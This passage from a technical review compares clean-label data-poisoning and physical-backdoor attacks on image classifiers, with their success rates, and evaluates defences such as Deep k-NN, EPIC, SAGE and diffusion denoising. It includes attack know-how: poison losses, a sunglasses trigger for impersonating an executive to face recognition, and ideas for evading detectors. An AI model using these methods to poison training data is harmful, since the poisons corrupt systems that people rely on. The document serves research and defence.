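Even a precise average can hide wide variation in an attack's success. Xu and colleagues measured an average of about 79% for gradient matching on planes, but while many of the attacks always worked, a sizeable minority mostly failed. There were signs of this variation much earlier. Huang and colleagues found a wide spread in success when they attacked 20 planes with poisoned frogs, and Shafahi and colleagues did better when they chose unusual planes as targets.

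To predict which targets are difficult without attacking them, Xu and colleagues train networks on clean data and record how consistently they classify each test image. With $M$ training runs of $N$ epochs each, an image's *ergodic prediction accuracy* is

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f_{m,n}(x^t)=y^t\big],$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is the classifier after epoch $n$ of run $m$ and $y^t$ is the true class. The bracket counts 1 for a correct classification and 0 for an error. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 epochs. An image with a high score is one that clean networks learn early and then keep classifying correctly.

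The experiment used 100 images from each of the ten classes: the 50 with the highest scores for reliable classification and the 50 with the lowest. Each image was attacked toward all nine other classes with eight victim models, for a total of 72,000 trials. Gradient matching succeeded in 47.28% of trials on the most reliably classified planes and 93.83% on the least reliably classified. For three car photographs with scores of 0.9988, 0.6775 and 0.0275, the success rates were 22.22%, 90.28% and 98.61%.

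Some of these successes may not be due to poison, because clean networks misclassify many of the low-scoring images, sometimes as the class the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and adversarial class for this reason before comparing adversarial classes. If they kept such pairs when comparing high and low scores, the 93.83% rate includes attacks that needed no poison. The 47.28% rate is less likely to be inflated in this way because clean networks almost always classify those planes correctly.

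The groups are also extremes. On 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between the score and gradient matching's success was −0.144, so the score accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for bullseye polytope, at −0.511. The score is therefore useful for finding a difficult test set for gradient matching, but it doesn't predict the attack's success on an ordinary image well.

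A network's final confidence cannot replace the score as a predictor of attack success. With bird as the adversarial class, attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time on high-scoring planes, whose final confidence averaged 0.9985. They succeeded 90.5% of the time on another group of planes with lower scores, whose final confidence averaged 0.9999. The residual at the end of training depends on this confidence and does not reflect what happens earlier. A poison acts throughout the victim's training, so it may have more opportunity to affect an image that the network takes longer to learn.

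The gap in success rates between high-scoring and low-scoring images depends on the budget. For dogs, a class that is easy to attack, the success rates at a budget of 1% were 96.3% on high-scoring images and 98.8% on low-scoring ones. At 0.1%, they were 26.3% and 66.2%. Comparing losses at a large budget could hide a real difference between them in the same way, because attacks using any of the losses would almost always succeed.

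Difficulty also depends on which class the attacker wants. For ships, the average success rate was 67% with the hardest adversarial class and 93% with the easiest. Xu and colleagues predict this difficulty using the gradient $g_t$ of the target image's loss under the adversarial label, which is also the gradient that poisons are optimized to match in gradient matching. Their *poisoning distance* is the smallest step along $-g_t$ from a clean network's weights that makes the network give the target image the adversarial class. For ships, the average distance was 0.119 for the hardest class and 0.085 for the easiest. The distance was also longer for the hardest class than for the easiest in seven of the other nine true classes. The exceptions were cats, by a small margin, and horses, where the easiest class had the longer distance.

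The variation between images also affects how much several victims per image contribute to an average. Suppose a study attacks $n$ target images with $m$ victims each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two victims on the same image. The variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

All $nm$ trials count as independent if $\rho$ is 0, but only the $n$ images do if $\rho$ is 1, because attacks on a given image then either always succeed or always fail. For the high-scoring planes attacked toward bird, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.37 across images, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.49. At that value, the design behind Geiping and colleagues' comparison of losses, with ten images and eight victims each, is equivalent to about 18 independent trials instead of 80. Adding target images would improve precision much more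 than adding victims.

### Where the pattern breaks

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with other networks and found one clear exception. The table lists success rates against victims trained from scratch, with a range where they tried two adversarial classes. The budget on Tiny ImageNet was only 0.05%.

| Reliability of the target in clean training | VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, gradient matching | VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope | VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, gradient matching | VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope |
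|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9–22% | 0% | 66–78% | 59–72% |
| Middle | 78–97% | 0–3% | 84–94% | 63–69% |
| Low | 100% | 66–69% | 25–53% | 34–75% |

On Tiny ImageNet, gradient matching did worst on the images that should have been easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because networks trained on only 500 images per class learn the classes less well, and their predictions for an image during training are too erratic to measure its difficulty. All the rates are multiples of 1/32, which would fit groups of four images, each tested on eight victim networks. If the groups were that small, the choice of images could explain much of the reversal.

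The table also gives one of the few comparisons of a feature loss and a gradient loss on the same victims trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope worked only on the least reliable images. On Tiny ImageNet, gradient matching averaged 67% over all six combinations and bullseye polytope averaged 62%, which is no clear difference. The usual claim that feature matching fails when the victim trains from scratch holds for typical images on CIFAR-10, but not for every dataset and target.

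Xu and colleagues left the convex polytope loss out of these experiments because it took too long to run. On one NVIDIA 4090 graphics card, a single run took 40 seconds with feature collision, 100 seconds with bullseye polytope and more than an hour with convex polytope. At an hour each, 9,000 convex polytope attacks would occupy the card for over a year.

### Three losses with the same physical triggers

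*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) compares the losses more closely, testing parameter, gradient and feature matching with the same triggers, victims and budgets. The triggers in these backdoor attacks are real objects. In the paper's scenario, an employee puts on a particular pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system misidentifies him as the chief executive. The poisons are slightly altered, correctly labelled photographs of the chief executive, and none of them contains the sunglasses.

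All three losses try to imitate what the victim would learn from photographs of the employee in sunglasses labelled as the chief executive. Write $\theta^*_{t+m}$ for the weights after $m$ training steps on those mislabelled photographs and $\theta_{t+1}$ for the weights after one step on the poisons, both starting from the same weights $\theta_t$. Parameter matching minimises

$$\frac{\|\theta^*_{t+m}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_{t+m}-\theta_t\|^2},$$

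which has the same form as the loss in FLIP, but the attacker adjusts pixels instead of labels. Gradient matching uses one minus the cosine, as in *Witches' Brew*. Feature matching minimises the squared distance between the average feature vector of the poisons and that of the trigger photographs. Apart from the scaling, this is bullseye polytope's loss with several views of the target.

Dao and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 for faces and a pretrained ResNet-18 for animals. In the animal tests, the attacker wanted a cat photographed with a tennis ball or a phone to be classified as a koala or a red panda. The attacker perturbed 10% of the adversarial class (26 to 30 images), with a bound of 16/255. Each rate in the table is an average over three runs.

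| Trigger | What the victim trains | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last layer | 88.6% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Sunglasses | All layers | 65.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | Last layer | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Fake beard | All layers | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | Last layer | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Tennis ball | All layers | 26.9% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
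| Phone | Last layer | 84.7% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Phone | All layers | 2.2% | 61.5% | 32.2% |

When the victim trains only the last layer, feature and gradient matching differ by at most 3 points. This is expected from the factorisation of the last-layer gradient, because matching the features also aligns the gradients. When the victim trains all the layers, they still tie on faces, but gradient matching leads by 16 points with the tennis ball and 29 with the phone. Feature matching's rates varied a lot over the three runs, with standard deviations of 9.5 points for the tennis ball and 12.5 for the phone. The phone gap is therefore better supported than the tennis-ball gap, which could be chance.

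Parameter matching imitates the victim's training most closely, but it did worst in the hard cases. This may be because distances between weights are hard to minimise in a space with so many dimensions and local minima, as Dao and colleagues suggest when they introduce gradient matching. Imitating the two-level problem more closely therefore does not guarantee a better attack if the optimiser cannot make the loss small.

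Some features of the design limit how far the rates generalise. Dao and colleagues measured success on all of the trigger photographs, including the half they had used to make the poisons. They also tested each trigger on only one randomly chosen pair of classes. For the trigger photographs, the gradient-matching attack used Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which worked better than cross-entropy, so the attack's lead may not come entirely from matching gradients.

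The pair of classes can greatly affect an attack's success rate. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) compared gradient matching, feature matching and MetaPoison on five pairs of people, with sunglasses as the trigger. With 10% of the adversarial class poisoned and a bound of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded on 97.8% to 100% of the trigger photographs for every pair. Feature matching ranged from 0% to 86.9%, averaging 30.6%. MetaPoison reached 13.4% on one pair and 0% on the other four.

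Feature matching did much worse in 2024 than in 2026, partly because the 2024 version used a different loss. It matched individual poisons to individual trigger photographs, as in the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues. Dao and colleagues compared that older attack with their new one, which matches averages, on fully fine-tuned animal classifiers. The success rate rose from 1.1% to 57.5% with the tennis ball and from 0.1% to 30.1% with the phone. The new attack also used a softer limit on the pixel changes and other refinements, so the gain does not come from matching averages alone. But it is consistent with bullseye polytope's advantage over feature collision.

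MetaPoison's failure in 2024 may reflect the test settings rather than a weakness of simulated training. Dao and colleagues gave every attack the same optimiser, learning rate and number of optimisation steps, but the same settings can suit some losses better than others. Huang and colleagues had also found that MetaPoison depends strongly on using many surrogates.

### The comparison nobody has run

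A search found no study that tests feature matching, soft-label matching and cross-entropy toward a class in the same set-up. Each published comparison covers part of the question, and most compare feature losses with gradient losses.

Cross-entropy appears in the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, in the backdoor attack that raises the loss on each base image before adding a trigger. That attack succeeded in only 1% of trials on CIFAR-10 when models were trained from scratch. The benchmark also applies its bound of 8/255 to the trigger, so the trigger is faint in the poisons, but the attacker adds the full patch at test time. In the re-created original set-up, with a bound of 16/255, the same attack succeeded in 86% of trials. The 1% is therefore not a fair measure of the loss. The attack also has a different goal from the triggerless attacks in the benchmark.

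Fowl and colleagues compared cross-entropy toward a paired class with an earlier attack based on gradient alignment. Both attacks were meant to lower accuracy on the whole test set. On ImageNet, the victim's accuracy was 37.58% after gradient alignment and 1.45% after cross-entropy. Gradient alignment could well be the stronger attack on a single target image, because cross-entropy toward a class does not use that image.

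## What each kind of poison leaves for a defender to detect

A defender can inspect the training set but does not know the target image, the adversarial class or the number of poisons. The traces a poison leaves depend partly on the attacker's loss. If a frog image is altered to match the target plane's features, it lies among planes in feature space but is still labeled frog. A frog altered to match the plane's soft label, or pushed toward the class plane, is easier to find because a network trained on clean data classifies it as a plane. In the running example, matching the soft label raises the poison's cross-entropy under its own label from 0.11 to 2.30. A poison optimized with cross-entropy toward its own label leaves no such clue, but it is almost useless to the attacker. Gradient matching constrains only the combined gradient of all the poisons, so a single poison need not resemble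 a plane.

The main detection experiments used feature losses, gradient matching and triggers. The clues for soft labels and cross-entropy are deductions from the formulas.

### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) look for images whose neighbours have a different label. The defender passes every training image through a trained network and records its feature vector. For each image, the defender finds the $k$ closest feature vectors and removes the image if its label is not the most common one among them.

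Suppose $n$ poisoned frogs surround the target plane. Each has at most $n-1$ other poisons among its $k$ nearest neighbours, so if $k$ is above $2n$ and enough clean planes are nearby, most of those neighbours are planes. The defender does not know $n$, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the number of images per class. If $k is much larger, the neighbours include images from other classes and the defender starts removing clean images.

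With this method, Peri and colleagues removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. Against convex polytope attacks, they removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. All the attacks had succeeded without a defence, but none worked after this filtering.

The conditions suited Deep k-NN because the networks that supplied the features had trained only on clean images, and the collision poisons contained a faint copy of the target image and had no fixed pixel bound. With a bound of 8/255, Han and colleagues found that Deep k-NN removed on average 34 out of 500 collision poisons and 65 out of 500 bullseye polytope poisons. At 22/255 it removed 115 and 219, respectively, as expected if a looser bound lets the poisons move further into the other class. A victim who trains from scratch also needs a network to compute the features. If that network has trained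 on the poisons, it may have moved them back among the clean frogs, as happened to the single poisoned frog of Shafahi and colleagues.

Deep k-NN has more trouble detecting gradient matching. At a bound of 16/255, it caught 39 of 500 gradient-matching poisons in the tests of Han and colleagues and 31 in those of *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024). For bullseye polytope, it caught 176 poisons in the first study and 431 in the second. The studies used different values of $k$, 5,000 and 500. Bullseye polytope still succeeded in 25% of trials after the 431 poisons were removed.

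An attacker can also win Deep k-NN's vote by using more poisons than there are clean images in the target's class. De Gaspari and colleagues did this by poisoning 14% of a small fine-tuning set with 50 images in each of ten classes. Among attacks that had worked without a defence, bullseye polytope still had an average success rate of 66% against Deep k-NN, and gradient matching 48%.

Their own detector records the mean and variance of an image's feature maps at every normalisation layer of a pretrained network, and removes the image if these statistics are closer to another class's average than to that of its own class. This reduced the two success rates to about 4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The gradient-matching poisons overlapped almost exactly with images of the target's class. This does not show that gradient-matching poisons made for training from scratch have misplaced features,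 because the extractor was frozen, and aligning the gradients then also aligns the features.

### Images with isolated gradients

EPIC, the defence of Yang and colleagues, compares gradients instead of features and works while the victim trains. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs when training from scratch, the defender computes a gradient $g_i$ for each image, taken at the input to the last layer. Within each class, the defender then picks $m$ representative images, called medoids, that together minimise

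$$\sum_i\ \min_{j\in S}\ \|g_i-g_j\|,$$

where $S$ is the set of medoids. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm adds one medoid at a time, always the one that lowers the sum most. It assigns every image to its closest medoid and deletes each medoid that has no other image assigned to it. Training continues on the remaining images, and the defender repeats the procedure every few epochs.

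For example, suppose five frog images have one-dimensional gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the defender's algorithm picks two medoids. It first picks 3 and then 10. The images at 1, 2 and 4 join the group around 3. The image at 10 is alone in its group, so the defender deletes it. If there were a second poison at 11, it would form a group with the one at 10, and the defender would keep both.

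Although effective poisons are made to imitate the same gradient, they become isolated during training. Yang and colleagues explain that each starts from a different base image, so its gradient takes its own path toward the target's. Along that path, the gradient resembles neither those of the other frogs nor those of the other poisons, and the defender has to delete the poison before its gradient reaches the target's. Poisons that the attacker could not bring close to the target's gradient stay in large groups and do little harm. Ranking images by loss or confidence did not find the effective poisons, because they were not the hardest images in their class.

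Yang and colleagues make between 10% and 30% of the images medoids, so a group contains only three to ten images on average, and many clean images are also alone in their groups. Against gradient matching with a bound of 8/255, the defense did more harm as the number of medoids increased.

| Share of images used as medoids | Attack success rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 94.95% |
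| 10% | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% |

Han and colleagues found that, against gradient matching at 16/255, EPIC removed 20,174 images on average, about 40% of CIFAR-10, but only about 60 of the 500 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have removed about 202 poisons. The low count is compatible with Yang and colleagues' explanation, since only about 40 of the 500 poisons may be effective, but Han and colleagues did not check whether the poisons EPIC removed were the effective ones. Against bullseye polytope with a frozen extractor, EPIC did better than chance, removing 481 poisons among 9,237 images.

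Deleting so many images does more harm when the training set is small. On the small fine-tuning sets that De Gaspari and colleagues used, EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to 74% at best. Yang and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy in transfer learning, but their victim retrained the last layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### Comparison with confirmed poisons

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, starts from a few images that an expert has verified. The standard set for CIFAR-10 contains two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, supplies the feature vectors. For each unverified image $i$, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between its feature vector and that of verified image $j$, and let $v_j$ be 1 if image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that image $i$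 is a poison is

$$\hat v_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

and the defender removes the image if this is at least one half. The scale $\tau$ determines how much the most similar images dominate, and the network learns it during training on CIFAR-100. No part of the model is fitted to the 22 verified images, so it cannot overfit them.

If the image has the same similarity $s_p$ to both poisons and $s_c$ to all 20 clean images, SAGE removes it when $s_p-s_c\ge\ln(10)/\tau$. For $\tau=13$, one of the values Han and colleagues report, the gap has to be at least 0.18. In practice the two clean frogs matter most, because they resemble the poisoned frogs more than ships or planes do. This probably explains why the clean images must cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about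 200 when the classes were balanced.

SAGE relies on poisons resembling one another, whichever loss produced them. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average for all three losses, and removed 769 to 995 images in total. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean and discards the lowest 1,000. Confusion training adds randomly mislabelled clean images to the data, so that the network fails to learn the clean images but still learns the poisons. The table gives the attack success rates after each defence, at bounds of 8, 16 and 22 in that order, from 20 trials per setting.

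| Loss | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC | Meta-Sift | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0, 0, 0% | 0, 10, 10% | 0, 0, 0% | 15, 25, 35% | 5, 5, 20% |
| Bullseye polytope | 0, 0, 0% | 20, 0, 10% | 10, 15, 0% | 25, 35, 40% | 45, 70, 25% |
| Gradient matching | 0–5% | 10, 10, 5% | 10, 5, 5% | 20, 40, 60% | 10, 15, 15% |

Gradient matching with a perturbation bound of 16/255 succeeded in one of 20 trials against either defense, SAGE or EPIC (5%, 95% interval 1% to 24%). SAGE removed about 897 images and EPIC removed 20,174.

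The gradient-matching row probably overstates how well all the defences work. Deep k-NN removed only 205 images at the 8/255 bound, yet test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Fowl and colleagues found that leaving out a fifth of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Something other than the missing images must therefore have changed the defended networks, and it may also have weakened the attack. Meta-Sift found only 24 of the 500 poisons at the same bound, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 20%. In this row, the number of poisons SAGE removed is therefore better evidence that it works than the attack's success rate against it.

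On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of the 250 bullseye polytope poisons. The attack then succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six, a difference that could be due to chance. EPIC left the success rate at 30%, whereas Yang and colleagues saw it fall from 40% to 0% on ten poisoned datasets.

SAGE also reduced the success rate of Narcissus, the attack with an optimised trigger, from 91.2% to 13.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 92.8%. Three other defences reduced Narcissus's success rate to between 4% and 12%, but lowered accuracy more than SAGE did. Against the attacks of Nguyen and colleagues, which add a fixed trigger to unusually hard images, SAGE left success rates between 27% and 46%. A defence called FLARE reduced those rates to 10% or less, but networks defended with it classified only about half of the clean images correctly.

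The main practical difficulty is obtaining confirmed poisons. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who checks at random and makes no mistakes has to examine about 200 images to find two poisons. An inspector who misses over 86% of poisons, as the professional annotators did, has to examine more than 1,400. A forensic investigation after a known incident might find poisons sooner. Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a poison is included in the verified set as a clean image.

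### Attackers who adapt to the detector

None of these detectors was published with a test against poisons designed to evade it. Han and colleagues discuss an attacker who makes the poisons less similar to confirmed poisons or more similar to clean images. This attacker does not know which images the defender will verify, and may not have the network that computes the similarities. An attacker who makes the poisons differ from one another is a more serious threat, because SAGE relies on the poisons resembling each other. Han and colleagues expect this change to make each poison less effective, but leave the experiment for future work.

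To evade EPIC, by contrast, an attacker needs effective poisons whose gradients form groups. Yang and colleagues argue that optimising the poisons to follow similar paths through training would take too much computation and might weaken them. They think choosing base images carefully is more promising for the attacker, but did not try it. Evading SAGE requires diverse poisons rather than grouped ones, so a defender who used both methods might be harder to evade. However, SAGE compares features and EPIC compares gradients, so poisons could have diverse features and still have grouped gradients.

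### Removing the perturbation instead of the image

A defender can clean every training image without identifying the poisons. Hong and colleagues add random noise to each image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct images from noisy versions. The noise obscures the attacker's faint pattern, which the diffusion model isn't trained to restore. The victim then trains on the cleaned images as usual.

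When the feature extractor was frozen, a small amount of noise ($\sigma=0.1$) cut bullseye polytope's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Training from scratch was harder to protect. The table shows gradient matching with a bound of 16/255 on the change to each pixel, and with a comparable bound on the overall length of the change to an image.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Success, pixel bound | Success, length bound | Accuracy, pixel bound |
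|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 65% | 71% | 92.3% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 54% | 86.5% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 10% | 71.9% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 11% | 46.0% |

The rates in the last row are weak evidence about poisoning. If 54% of test images are misclassified and the errors are spread evenly over nine classes, about 6% of target images receive the adversarial class by accident. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised accuracy at $\sigma=0.25$ to 79.0%, with no successful attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope still succeeded every time at $\sigma=0.1$.

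The defence also has a certified version, which guarantees that poisoning within a certain limit cannot change the prediction for a given test image. The defender repeats the noising, denoising and training many times and takes a majority vote. If at least a share $p>\tfrac12$ of the networks would vote for the winning class, the limit is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the defender estimates a lower bound for $p$ from the votes. The guarantee holds with high probability, applies to the vote and not to any single network, and does not cover triggers, because these change the test image as well.

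Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 networks for this in 1.7 GPU-days, using a fast training procedure. Accuracy ranged from 92% down to 58%, depending on the noise. Even if all 10,000 networks agreed, $R$ would be only about $3.2\,\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence. They define the size of an attack as the sum of the lengths of the changes to all the images. One image changed by 8/255 everywhere contributes 1.74, so 500 such poisons add up to 870. The certificate therefore covers only attacks far smaller than those in the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that either the certificate understates the defense's robustness or current attacks are far from the strongest possible.

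Another family of certificates limits the number of altered images instead of the size of the changes. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each and lets them vote. Each altered image affects only one network, so it can change only one vote. With 250 networks, even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the result against 125 altered images, a quarter of the usual 500. Each network also trains on only a small part of the data. When Hong and colleagues tested a refined version with 250 networks, gradient matching succeeded in 10% of trials and accuracy was 70.2%. Newer work on certificates includes *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which covers both poisoning and differential privacy, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026).

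*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster defense without that guarantee. Its network divides an image into 64 regions, replaces the description of each with the closest of 512 learned patterns, and rebuilds the image from these. The replacement usually removes faint perturbations. The defense cut the success rate of gradient matching from 44% to zero, bullseye polytope from 46% to zero, and Narcissus from 44% to 1.6%. JPEG compression did almost as well in the same comparison, with rates of 0%, 0% and 1.8%, so the network's main advantage over JPEG is 1 to 3 points of accuracy.

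Branch and colleagues write that attackers cannot bypass the replacement step, but report no test against an attacker who knows about it. Optimising poisons through the step is harder because it has no useful gradient. Peri and colleagues note that attackers who alter test images have overcome similar obstacles by substituting a differentiable approximation.
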